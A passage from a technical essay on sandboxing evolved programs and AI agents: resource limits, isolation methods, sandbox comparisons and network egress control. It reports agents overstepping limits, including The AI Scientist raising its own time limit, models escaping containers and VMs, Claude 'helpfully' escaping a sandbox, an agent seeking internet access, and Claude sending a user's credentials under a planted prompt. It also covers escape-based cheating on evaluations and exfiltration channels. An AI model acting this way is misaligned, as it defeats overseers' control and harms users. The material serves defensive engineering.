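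Ray replied that domesticated organisms do not survive in the wild. Bananas planted in a rain forest, for example, die. An organism that spent time on someone else's calculation would copy itself more slowly than its rivals, so selection would eliminate either the organism or the part of it that did the calculating. Others thought a talented programmer would enjoy the challenge and might design an organism that survived long enough to finish the calculation.

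There is some evidence for Ray's view. Ofria and Wilke report that when Adami wanted organisms in Tierra to evolve simple arithmetic in 1992, he gave them extra processor time for correct answers. The bonus had to exceed the time the calculation took, or calculating would not have helped them reproduce. An outsider's calculation would earn no bonus, so it would be a burden on the organism. However, selection takes time to remove a burden, and the outsider needs the organism to last only until the answer is ready. Ray had also suggested inserting useful software into organisms and letting it evolve there, which is technically close to what the outsider would do.

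Ray described a better attack than Shimomura's to the group. An outsider could set up fake Tierra computers that continuously sent organisms into the network, so it would not matter how fast selection removed them. Everyone agreed that this could work but would be very difficult, and they proposed tools to detect such a flood. A single well-designed organism would probably be impossible to spot, but its owner would have to collect the results, and that traffic might be detectable.

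The other threat came from a function called tping, which tells an organism how fast Tierra is running on a distant computer. Because Tierra uses only the processor time that the computer's owner leaves spare, its speed reveals how busy the owner is. Like a covert channel, tping would therefore carry information that nobody had meant to send, and somebody who collected these speeds might work out when people were at their desks.

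Removing the function would have damaged the experiment, because the proposal depended on organisms being able to sense where processor time was available. The participants wanted Tierra's documentation to explain these two threats. Neither threat requires an organism to run outside Tierra, so the argument that organisms are inert data does not apply to them.

### Core War with language models

Core War returned to research in January 2026, with a language model writing the warriors. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied an arms race, in which each new program has to beat opponents that are also improving. They were interested partly because attackers and defenders in computer security already use language models against each other. Core War suited them because its warriors attack each other and because Redcode can in principle express any computation.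 They also valued its isolation, writing that because the machine and its language are both artificial, it is "impossible for any generated code to execute outside the sandbox".

The procedure starts with one warrior. In the first round, a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and modifies warriors to beat it. In each later round, the model has to produce a warrior that does well against all the previous winners at once. During a round, the program keeps the best warrior of each type, with types defined by how many parallel processes a warrior starts and how much of the memory it uses. This rule preserves variety, and the search did much worse without it.

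Warriors score points by staying alive and outliving others. In a battle between N warriors, N points are spread evenly over the battle's duration, and the warriors alive at each moment share that moment's points equally. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. Each battle lasts up to 80,000 steps in a memory of 8,000 cells, and the final score is the average of 20 battles from random starting positions.

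The first experiment used a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Without evolution, a warrior the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7% of them. After 1,000 steps of evolution against each opponent, the evolved warriors together beat 89.1% of the human ones and beat or tied with 96.3%. But they were specialists, and a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average.

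Further rounds produced better all-rounders. Kumar and colleagues ran the full procedure 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors, which the later rounds had not targeted. The average share of human warriors that a winner beat or tied with rose from round to round, and one warrior beat about 80% of them. Winners from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied.

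The experiment also unintentionally tested the sandbox. Some of the model's warriors exploited gaps in the simulator, an existing one written in Python. One gap let numbers grow exponentially until they were astronomically large, and the researchers had to wrap the simulator in extra code to handle such cases. No Redcode ran outside the simulator, so their claim still holds as worded. But a Python integer takes up more of the real computer's memory as it grows, so a program in an invented language can still strain the host. The interpreter's author has to limit every quantity that a candidate can increase, even those that seem harmless.

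The isolation also covers only the warriors. Kumar and colleagues suggest applying the same search procedure to real attacks and defences in computer security. The procedure would transfer easily because it needs only a way to write and score candidates, but candidates written for real computers would need a different sandbox.

### Inventing a language or cutting one down

Most people who evolve programs today want them in a language that others use, so a common compromise is to run candidates in such a language with the dangerous functions removed. In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolved short Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft. The programs ran with "restricted builtins", meaning they could use only some of the functions Python normally provides. A program that caused an error got the lowest score.

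Both approaches limit what a candidate can do. Redcode has only the abilities that somebody added to it, so if Dewdney forgot something, a warrior is missing a feature. Python can already open files, make network connections and start other programs, so the designer has to find and close every way of doing these things. Missing one may let a candidate open a file.

Removing a function's name is also weaker than never having built the function. The candidate runs inside the Python interpreter's process, and the interpreter can still open files because other parts of the program need it to. Safety then depends on the candidate having no other way to open them. Guo and colleagues describe their restriction in one sentence and report no attempt to break it. That may be enough for landing a simulated spacecraft, particularly as the model had no reason to look for files. Searches that run for longer,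 or that reward a candidate for something a file could supply, also need a barrier outside the language.

Language models have had little training on invented languages, which is a disadvantage here. The 1.7% success rate of GPT-4.1 mini's first attempts probably reflects this, since Kumar and colleagues note that Redcode is rare in training text. They had to include a short manual for the language in the model's instructions. Guo and colleagues could rely on what their model had already learned about Python. After about 200 calls to it, they had a 59-line program that an engineer could read, change and use the same day. The program landed successfully 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, although the network's average score was higher.

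### Getting results out

A Tierra organism's code is useless on any other machine, which is the point of the design and also its main drawback. The code also runs slowly, because the real computer has to carry out many instructions for each instruction on the invented one. On Ray's first laptop, Tierra ran a little over 3,000 instructions a second.

A programmer can learn a technique from evolved code and use it elsewhere, even if the code itself cannot leave the sandbox. After one run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray found that an organism had evolved a known programming technique called unrolling the loop. The ancestor's copying routine takes six steps for each instruction it copies. Four do the copying, and the other two check whether the job is finished and jump back to the start. The evolved organism copied three instructions before each check, which cut the average to fewer than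 five steps per instruction. Reading evolved code takes time, though, and according to Levy, Ray carefully studied only a small share of the more evolved organisms.

Ray hoped people would explore the network version like naturalists, catching promising organisms and breeding them into useful software, as earlier people had done with wolves and wild corn. Before delivery, breeders would "neuter" the organisms so that they could no longer reproduce, and customers would run them without mutations. Somebody might also translate them into code that runs directly on the customer's computer, to make them faster.

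Translating an organism out of Tierra's invented language would remove the protection the language had given. In that language, the organism is data to a customer's computer, but its translation is an ordinary program with whatever access the customer's system allows. Neutering stops the program from spreading and evolving but doesn't change the rest of its behaviour. Ray did not expect anyone to check that behaviour by reading the code, and argued that people could judge evolved software by its performance, as they judge a guard dog by whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family.

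## Limiting time, memory and other resources

Judging a program by its performance, as Ray proposed, means running it, and some evolved programs never finish. One wrong jump can trap a program in an endless loop. The evaluator cannot screen out all such programs beforehand, because no general test can determine for every program whether it will stop. Even a program that has run for an hour may be stuck or may be a minute from finishing. The evaluator therefore sets a limit and stops any program that exceeds it. The limit must be enforced from outside the program, because a program stuck in a loop never reaches a later instruction that would stop it.

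### Steps, processor time and clock time

If candidates run on a simulated computer, the interpreter can count the instructions they execute, as in the Core War battles that ended after 80,000 steps. The count is the same on a fast machine and a slow one, so a researcher can repeat the experiment exactly. But some instructions take far longer than others. Multiplying two million-digit numbers may count as one step, just like adding 2 and 3.

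Ordinary programs run without such an interpreter, so evaluators usually limit their time instead. Operating systems record how much processor time each program uses. This measure is fair on a busy machine because it doesn't count the time a candidate spends waiting its turn. It also doesn't count time when the candidate is doing nothing.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, exposed that gap. According to Lehman and colleagues, one project limited each program's processor time to prevent runaway computation, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A program sleeps by having the operating system suspend it for a while. It uses no processor time while suspended, so these programs never reached the limit.

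A limit on clock time, the time that passes on an ordinary clock, catches programs that sleep, but whether a program meets it depends on what else the machine is doing. A program that finishes in 50 seconds on an idle computer may miss a 60-second limit when other candidates compete for the same processor. If speed counts towards the score, this variation affects the score too. In one task in *Let the Barbarians In*, running time was part of the score, and the researchers had to isolate their experiments from interference. It makes sense to use both a processor-time limit, for fairness, and a longer clock-time limit, for programs that wait.

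The limits also have to cover every stage of an evaluation. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a talk about GenProg, Weimer (2013) recalls that the team had prepared for endless loops in the tests but not in compilation. Some programs, such as programming-language interpreters, run parts of themselves while being built, so a faulty candidate could hang before any test began. Weimer also suggests checking whether an endless loop could pass any of the tests. For example, a test that only checks the output for a forbidden word may pass a program that never prints anything. The evaluator should therefore count any run it cuts off as a failure, whatever the output.

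### Memory, disk, processes and output

GenProg also produced programs that allocated more and more memory in an endless loop. When Linux runs out of memory, it kills a process to free some, and Weimer reports that it sometimes killed GenProg itself. The only limit was the machine's total memory, which GenProg shared with the programs it produced. If each program had had its own limit, Linux would have killed the program that exceeded it.

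Disk space and the number of processes need limits too. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system in which language models propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper on the results. In one run, the experiment saved its state after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte. In another, the script launched new copies of itself, and the number of processes grew until somebody stepped in. A time limit has to cover a candidate together with everything it starts, because a separate limit on each process would restart with every new copy.

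A candidate can exhaust another program's memory. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Lehman and colleagues describe one entry, an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away. Making such a move at once won many games, because the opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

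The competition needed a limit on output, such as a rule against moves more than a thousand squares from the nearest piece. A memory limit on each player would not have helped, because the winner needed very little memory and the losers would still have crashed at their own limits. Evaluators of ordinary programs also need an output limit, because they have to store and read whatever a candidate prints.

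### Bloat

Resource use can also grow gradually without any candidate doing anything unusual. In genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves programs, candidates tend to get longer over the generations. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) defines bloat as uncontrolled growth in size without any significant improvement in fitness. Much of the extra code has no effect. It may add zero to a number or sit in a branch that never runs.

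*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) gives an explanation, which goes back to Andrew Singleton, of why evolved programs accumulate useless code. Genetic programming typically makes a child by replacing a randomly chosen piece of one parent with a piece of another. Suppose that 20 of a program's instructions matter and that each replacement changes one instruction. If the program has no other instructions, every replacement changes one that matters. If it also has 180 useless instructions, nine in ten replacements change a useless one, and the child works as well as its parent. The longer program scores no better, but more of its children keep its score, so its descendants spread. They inherit the useless code, and those with more of it are even better protected.

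*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites Walter Tackett's finding that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat when the algorithm ignored fitness. This fits the protection account because it ties bloat to selection, but it doesn't prove that protection is the reason. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) lists several other theories. According to one, programs always have more room to grow than to shrink, because the same solution can be written at many lengths, with a shortest version but no longest one.

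Useless code takes up memory and makes evaluations take more computation. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* notes that deleting it in every generation makes the results significantly worse, supposedly because useful code loses its protection. A common alternative is to cap the size or depth of programs.

Tierra's organisms became shorter because they copied themselves, and shorter organisms took less time to copy. In genetic programming the algorithm copies the candidates, so length doesn't put a candidate at a disadvantage unless the designer penalizes it.

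Program length still matters when language models write the programs, even though they don't cut programs at random points. In *Let the Barbarians In*, programs evolved with GPT-5 averaged 461 lines, against 289 with Gemini 3. With one of the evolution systems, GPT-5 did better on problems that combined several techniques. But in a networking task, its longer code contained memory faults that the shorter code did not. The paper recommends filtering out overlong programs.

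### Limits that a candidate can edit or intercept

A limit is useless if the candidate can change it. The developers of The AI Scientist gave each experiment two hours. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after one experiment ran out of time, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. This could have worked only if nothing outside the edited code enforced the two-hour limit.

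Programmers often raise the limit when a slow job times out, and the language model probably made this edit because it was trained on a great deal of their code. The developers describe such attempts as occasional and easy to spot. Even so, the 2024 paper recommended containers and storage limits, while *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) still describes the system as having "minimal direct sandboxing".

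Freedom to edit code was also useful. In one set of experiments the developers had forgotten to create a folder for the results, and every run that produced a paper had found and fixed the mistake. It is therefore better to enforce the limit outside the code than to forbid editing. *CodeScientist* (2025), which describes a similar research system, limits each round of debugging to 90 minutes and an experiment's rounds to six hours in total. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that run studies with human participants, in which the coding agent adjusts its own time limit up to a fixed ceiling, because some statistical models take long to compute.

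A candidate may also get past a limit by catching the error that should stop it. One task in *Let the Barbarians In* was to evolve a program that assigns AI models to graphics processors. The language model could rewrite the whole file, including the variable that held the processors' memory limit, and one rewrite deleted that variable. Looking up the missing limit then caused an error that would normally have stopped the program, but the new program caught the error, as programs often do, and carried on without a limit. This limit seems to have been part of the task and not a cap on the candidate's own memory. Such a cap would fail in the same way, though, if it worked only by raising an error inside the candidate.

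The enforcer therefore has to be something the candidate cannot edit or intercept, usually the operating system. Linux, for example, has a soft limit and a hard limit on processor time. When a process reaches the soft limit, Linux sends a warning, which the process can catch and ignore. At the hard limit, Linux ends the process, and no code inside it can prevent this. An ordinary process can lower its hard limit but not raise it.

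These two limits apply to each process separately. The evaluator can use a Linux feature called control groups to cap the total memory and number of processes for a candidate and everything it starts. If a supervising program times the candidate, the candidate must not have permission to stop that program. Weimer lists programs that killed the command shell that launched them.

### Setting limits for a population of 1,000

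Suppose that an evolutionary run has 1,000 candidates in each generation and tests 20 at a time on a machine with 64 GB of memory. In a trial with a generous limit, 900 candidates finish in 10 seconds, 60 take 40 seconds and 40 never stop. With a 60-second limit, the total running time is

900 × 10 + 60 × 40 + 40 × 60 = 13,800 seconds

or 690 seconds when 20 candidates run at once and the work divides evenly. The table compares this with a tighter limit and a looser one.

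| Limit per candidate | Time per generation | Time for 100 generations | Working candidates lost per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 9 minutes | 15 hours | 60 |
| 60 seconds | 11.5 minutes | 19 hours | 0 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours 10 minutes | 9 days | 0 |

Under the one-hour limit, the 40 programs that never stop take up 93% of the time. The 20-second limit saves little more than two minutes per generation over the 60-second limit, and it discards 60 working programs. If slow programs are as good as fast ones on average, the best candidate will be among those 60 in about one generation out of 16. The loss is greater if slow programs are better, which is likely in tasks that reward a thorough search. A tight limit also makes speed part of the fitness function, even if the designer didn't intend it.

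Mathematical searches with AlphaEvolve avoid some of this trade-off. Georgiev and colleagues evolve programs that look for a mathematical object, give each program a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and score the best object it finds. A slow program can then earn a lower score instead of none. The total processor time is also predictable, since 1,000 programs that each run for 100 seconds on one processor use about 28 hours in total.

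Even a candidate that should be stopped for exceeding a resource limit may be worth keeping as a parent. In *Let the Barbarians In*, one program hit a 600-second limit. An automatic repair step then produced a version that took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

Memory limits need some slack because programs use memory in bursts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares six resource settings for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for coding agents. When the system killed any task that exceeded its recommended resources, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. That fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap. An evolutionary run could lose candidates in the same way, although evolved programs may use memory differently from agents.

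Most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest setting would have failed anyway, and raising the cap to three times the recommended amount made no clear difference to the success rate. Removing the cap altogether then raised the success rate by almost four percentage points, partly because agents could install large software libraries and run tests that need a lot of memory. A very loose limit can therefore change what a test measures. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and killing it only if it exceeds a higher limit.

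On the 64 GB machine, the evaluator could guarantee each candidate 1 GB of memory and kill it at 3 GB. If all 20 candidates reached 3 GB at once, they would use 60 GB and leave 4 GB for the evaluator and the operating system. A disk limit of 100 MB per candidate would keep the total at 2 GB if the evaluator deletes each candidate's files after scoring it. Otherwise, a generation could leave behind 100 GB of files.

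Limits that suit the first generation may be too tight for later ones. If bloat doubles running times, candidates that took 40 seconds will take 80, and a 60-second limit will start removing working programs. The evaluator should record how many candidates hit each limit. When that number rises, running a few of those candidates for longer can show whether they are stuck or just slow.

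## Isolating the host from code that really runs

Time and memory limits don't stop a candidate from deleting the experimenter's files, because deleting them takes only a fraction of a second. Unlike Tierra's organisms, an ordinary program can try to open or delete any file, so the sandbox has to restrict file access.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, usually isolates the host from the candidate program. Programs use the disk, the network and other programs by sending the kernel requests, known as system calls, and the kernel checks each one against the program's permissions. But the kernel is itself a very large program with flaws. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counts about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel over the two years to May 2026. Most are probably irrelevant to any particular sandbox, but one that lets a program exceed its permissions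 can undo every restriction the kernel enforces. Stronger forms of isolation therefore put other software between the candidate and the host's kernel, though that software can have flaws too.

### From a restricted process to a separate computer

The lightest option is to run the candidate as an ordinary process and have the host's kernel block its access to most files and network addresses. The candidate still shares the kernel and installed software with everything else on the host, but it starts almost instantly and needs no separate environment. Anthropic added such a sandbox to its coding agent, Claude Code, which can then write only to the project's folder and has no network access by default. This reduced the number of times the agent asked its user for permission by 84%. The two restrictions depend on each other because, as Anthropic points out, an agent with network access could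 send out private keys, and one with free access to files could easily escape the sandbox and get network access.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools, which run directly on the host. Anthropic therefore considers it insufficient for fully unattended work. It suits a programmer working alongside the agent.

A container restricts what its processes can see, so a candidate program cannot refer to most of what is on the host. Its system calls still go to the host's kernel. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (Gurramkonda, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reviews published comparisons and finds that containers generally start faster than virtual machines, take up less space and run many programs at nearly full speed. Containers are a reasonable choice for evolved programs that may be faulty but gain nothing by attacking the host.

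Google's gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program on the host. It intercepts most of the candidate's system calls and handles them itself, so the candidate can reach few faults in the host's kernel. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that each container gets a separate gVisor kernel, written largely in a language that prevents many memory errors. System calls are slower under gVisor, which should matter little for a program that mostly calculates but may greatly slow one that opens thousands of small files. Some programs will not run at all, because gVisor does not support every Linux system call, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025). Anyscale, which offers gVisor sandboxes, advertises start-up times of under a second. This makes gVisor practical for running many short, untrusted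 programs on shared servers.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor. A candidate that takes over this kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor before it can affect the host. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, simulate as little hardware as possible. Amazon's Firecracker, for example, provides a network connection and a disk but no USB or graphics processor, which saves memory and start-up time, as *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) describes. Leaving out a device also removes code that could contain a flaw. But Firecracker doesn't suit candidates that need a graphics processor, such as programs that train neural networks. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, lists Amazon's cloud services and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel among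 those that run untrusted code in Firecracker.

A full virtual machine simulates a whole computer, usually including a display, and can run almost any operating system. It needs more memory and takes longer to start than a small one. It also simulates more devices, which gives attackers more code to attack, so it is not necessarily more secure. It suits tests that need a desktop or an unusual operating system.

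Anthropic chose full virtual machines for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because its users often cannot judge whether a command is safe. The agent can access only one folder on the host, which the user selects. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control program outside and kept only code execution inside. Some corporate customers also complained that their security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing.

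Finally, the candidate can have a computer of its own. It then shares no kernel, hypervisor or memory with the experimenter's machine, only whatever connects the two, such as a network cable or a disk carried between them. Ray's abandoned plan to put metal bars over a computer's disk drive was an attempt at this kind of isolation. Somebody has to buy the machine and restore it after each candidate, and wiping the disk may not be enough, because many components store their own software. This is rarely practical for every candidate in an evolutionary run with thousands of them. Separate hardware makes most sense for a few especially dangerous programs, or for candidates that have to control real equipment.

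### What the 2026 comparison measured

*SideKernel* assumes that microVMs isolate better than containers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products with default settings on the same Linux server and found that the difference depends partly on the product.

| Product | Type | Host details revealed (28 checks) | Risky features within reach (of 14) | Escape flaws among published flaws, two years | Age of the isolation software |
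|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 11 | 4 of 4 | Current |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 2 | 5 | 0 of 3 | Current |
| E2B (self-hosted) | Small virtual machine | 0 | 7 | 2 of 2 | 399 days |
| microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 0 | 11 | None published | Updated every 1–3 months |
| arrakis | Small virtual machine | 1 | 12 | 1 of 2 | 471 days |

How much a candidate can learn about the host depends closely on the type of isolation. Daytona's container revealed details including the processor model, total memory, kernel version and disk serial numbers. An agent can use such details to work out where it is running, as OpenClaw did at AISI.

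The type of sandbox does not determine how many risky features are within reach. Of 14 operating-system features that attackers have used in the past, two of the small virtual machines exposed at least as many as the container did. Andronchik and Lokhmakov stress that reaching a feature is not the same as exploiting it. In a virtual machine, a flaw may also lie in the machine's own kernel, so the attacker would still have to get past the hypervisor. The result does show how much configuration matters. Firecracker's process on the host may make only 55 kinds of system call and gVisor's 84, whereas microsandbox runs its hypervisor without a system-call filter. Daytona gives its containers extra privileges that switch off several of Docker's usual protections, so its figures are not a fair measure of a carefully configured container.

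Counts of published flaws are difficult to compare, because more searching finds more flaws. gVisor's developers continuously test it with automatically generated inputs and publish the results. Nobody appears to have tested microsandbox's isolation software in this way, so its lack of published flaws is little evidence that it is secure, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of the ranking. The kinds of flaw are more informative than the counts. All four published flaws in the software behind Daytona's containers could allow an escape, compared with none of the three in gVisor. Flaws that might allow an escape became public in 2026 for both Firecracker and the hypervisor behind arrakis.

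The sandboxes differed most in how up to date they were. The developers of the isolation software nearly always released a fix by the day they announced the flaw, and gVisor's fixes came out months before the announcement. But arrakis was still using a version of its isolation software from February 2025 and had missed 12 releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona, which had the weakest type of isolation, was up to date. A strong type of sandbox therefore helps less if nobody is responsible for updating it.

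Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall ranking. They did not attempt escapes or compare speeds, and they assumed a single organisation running untrusted code on its own machines. Their comparison is still unusual. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never against one another on a shared benchmark.

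### GenProg in the cloud

Researchers used virtual machines for evolved programs long before AI agents. In 2011, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs for *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*. For each bug, they ran ten independent searches, each on a virtual machine rented from Amazon with two processor cores and 1.7 GB of memory. A search bred 40 candidates at a time and stopped after ten generations or 12 hours, or as soon as any of the ten searches found a repair that passed all the tests.

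GenProg repaired 55 of the bugs for $403 in total, or $7.32 per repair. Successful runs took 96 minutes on average, and failed runs took 11.2 hours. Each run included an hour's wait for Amazon to supply machines at the cheapest rate, 7.4 cents an hour. Paying 18.4 cents an hour would have avoided the wait, cutting the average successful run to 36 minutes but raising the cost per repair to $18.30.

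GenProg had previously stored every candidate as a complete program, but for at least 36 of the bugs, a population of these would not have fitted into the machines' 1.7 GB of memory. So the team switched to storing each candidate as a list of edits to the original program. Together with other changes to the search, this also made GenProg find repairs more often.

Each GenProg search ran in the same virtual machine as the candidates it was testing. A candidate that crashed the machine could ruin that search but not the other nine, and it could not reach the researchers' own computers. The virtual machine did not protect GenProg or its test files from the candidates. That would have required another barrier inside the virtual machine.

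### The UK AI Security Institute's toolkit

AISI's sandboxing toolkit, released on 7 August 2025, separates the tested code from the software that runs the test. It works with Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for testing AI models. Inspect and the model stay outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and returns the output.

This separation lets evaluators change the sandbox without changing the rest of the test. The design still requires Inspect to read whatever the sandbox returns, and AISI mentions the risk that an agent might use that output to attack Inspect itself.

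The toolkit's guidance grades the isolation of tools, host and network separately, which is useful because a test may need a lot of one kind and little of another. A model that can only search the web needs careful network controls, but it runs no code that could attack the host. An agent looking for flaws in a program needs strong host isolation and may need no network.

Besides virtual machines, the toolkit originally offered Docker containers for simple tests and Kubernetes (which manages large numbers of containers) for more complex ones. Inspect's current list of extensions also includes AISI's software for using Amazon's virtual machines. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the toolkit's sandboxes. Inspect can also run commands with no isolation, but AISI's *Sandboxes* restricts this to tests already running inside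 another sandbox.

### A second barrier

Putting one sandbox inside another protects the host if the inner one fails. If a candidate has a 1% chance of getting through each of two barriers, and those chances are independent, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through both.

Two nested barriers are not independent if both rely on the same software. A container inside another container still uses the host's kernel, so a single flaw there might defeat both. Combining different types of barrier is better, and Gurramkonda and colleagues recommend containers inside hardened virtual machines as a practical balance for cloud systems. A candidate then needs one flaw to leave the container and another to leave the virtual machine. But nesting can weaken the inner barrier. For instance, when Claude Code runs in a container without special privileges, its built-in sandbox works only with a less strict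 setting.

To measure whether AI agents can break out of containers, AISI ran each container inside a hardened virtual machine. An agent that escaped its container still could not reach real infrastructure, so AISI could safely record the escape.

### Disposable environments and absent passwords

A candidate that never leaves its sandbox can still affect the candidates that use the sandbox after it. In one repair experiment, for example, a program deleted the expected outputs, which gave perfect scores to its peers as well as itself. Such changes don't carry over if the evaluator runs each candidate in a clean copy of the environment.

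How often an evaluator can practically do this depends on the start-up time. In the earlier run, a generation of 1,000 candidates, evaluated 20 at a time, took 11.5 minutes. Starting a fresh virtual machine for each candidate would add 25 minutes to every generation if each machine took 30 seconds to start. An environment that started in half a second would add 25 seconds.

Evaluators can also save the state of a ready-to-use machine and restore it after each candidate. DeltaBox, one of the systems in Rashidi's survey, saves only what has changed since the last copy and can save or restore a state in a few milliseconds. Reinforcement learning needs especially many clean environments. On the website of CoreWeave, a cloud company, Brian Belgodere of IBM Research describes starting thousands of sandboxes in parallel for each training step.

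Resetting the environment cannot undo the theft of credentials. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 repeats of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Training the model to detect suspicious instructions helped little because the instructions came from its own user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and controlling its network connections.

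Agents often need to use an account. Claude Cowork therefore keeps the user's passwords on the host and gives the virtual machine a temporary token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can cancel separately. For programming sessions in Anthropic's cloud, a program outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token and issues a more limited one for use inside. An agent can still misuse the limited token, but only within its permissions.

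### How well the barriers hold against AI agents

In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that frontier models, when asked, could often escape containers that had common configuration mistakes. GPT-5.6-Cyber also escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine in an August test by the security firm Trail of Bits. Schneier (2026) quotes the firm's conclusions in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

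Stronger configurations were harder to escape. In AISI's test, no model solved the hardest scenarios, which AISI thought would take an experienced security professional one to two hours. Every successful escape used a publicly known type of weakness, so correct settings and installing updates promptly would have prevented many of the escapes. In the virtual-machine test, Firecracker provided "some containment", according to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), although vulnerabilities remained.

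AISI's results are also likely to date quickly. Success rates rose steadily as models were given more computation, and much stronger models have appeared since March. While AISI was building the test, one model found a way out that the designers had not intended. Anyone building a sandbox could leave a similar gap, since even specialists designing one to study escapes did so.

Anthropic's experience in everyday use is more encouraging. It reports that gVisor, Linux's system-call filters and the hypervisors it uses have all been dependable, while a network filter it wrote itself failed. This is a good reason to use widely tested software where possible, but it is weaker evidence about determined attacks, since most users' agents are not trying to escape. However, Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, so an evaluator cannot assume that only a hostile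 agent will try to get out.

### When escaping is easier than the task

The task itself can give an agent a reason to attack its sandbox. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) make this argument about tests of hacking ability in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*. In such a test, an agent must find a flaw in a program, but the sandbox and the scoring system also have flaws, which the agent can attack with the same skill. If it can reach the correct answers by breaking out, it can get a perfect score without examining the target.

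They conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target. If the target is a thoroughly checked cryptographic library and the test runs on an average Linux system, the agent may find it easier to escape the container than to find a subtle flaw in the library. A sandbox that is good enough for easy targets can therefore become inadequate when the evaluators choose harder ones. An evaluator testing whether an agent can break a hypervisor also needs to contain the test with something stronger than that hypervisor.

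Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish outer protections, such as hardware isolation, from inner protections, which depend on the model having learned not to cheat. In their view, current security tests rely almost entirely on inner protections. This reliance is risky when the test rewards the agent for thinking like an attacker.

Evaluators can remove much of the incentive to escape a sandbox by keeping the answers on a different system, so that escaping does not improve the score. An agent may still break out by mistake or because it expects to find the answers, so evaluators still need a strong barrier and have to find out how strong it is.

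Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest testing an environment by telling an agent to break it within a budget, such as $10,000. If the agent fails, and solving the tasks honestly costs less than that budget, then cheating is probably not the cheaper route. They call this a rough measure, not a guarantee. A failed attempt does not rule out a rare flaw. The result also applies only to the agent tested, so evaluators would have to repeat the test for each more capable model.

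## Controlling what the sandbox can contact

A sandbox that completely protects its host can still let a candidate harm other people over a network. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents under test had attacked, or tried to attack, somebody else's systems. Preventing this requires controlling egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox.

### Four ways to control egress

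The simplest way to control what a sandbox can contact is to give it no network connection. Most evolved programs don't need one, since they only calculate and the evaluator can collect their results from outside. For an agent, someone has to put every file and software package it will need into the sandbox beforehand. If they forget one, the task may become impossible, and some agents then look for a way out. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent in training that had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. After a long search for alternatives, it tried to get onto the internet through one of the few services it could contact.

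A fixed list of permitted destinations can let an agent download software from one site and contact nothing else. The list controls where traffic goes but not what it contains. If users can post on a permitted site, so can the agent. The Anthropic sandbox that let a user's files out through a permitted connection had this weakness. Blocking uploads helps, but the agent can still send information through its choice of what to request. If it may request any of 1,024 files, each request can convey ten bits to anyone who sees it.

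A broker is a program outside the sandbox that fetches things on the sandbox's behalf. When the agent requests a software package, for example, the broker checks the request, downloads the package and passes it on. The agent can then install software or read web pages without its own internet connection. But the broker has the access that the sandbox lacks, and it processes requests that the agent writes. If a flaw lets the agent misuse the broker, the agent gains that access. The broker therefore has to be as secure as the rest of the barrier.

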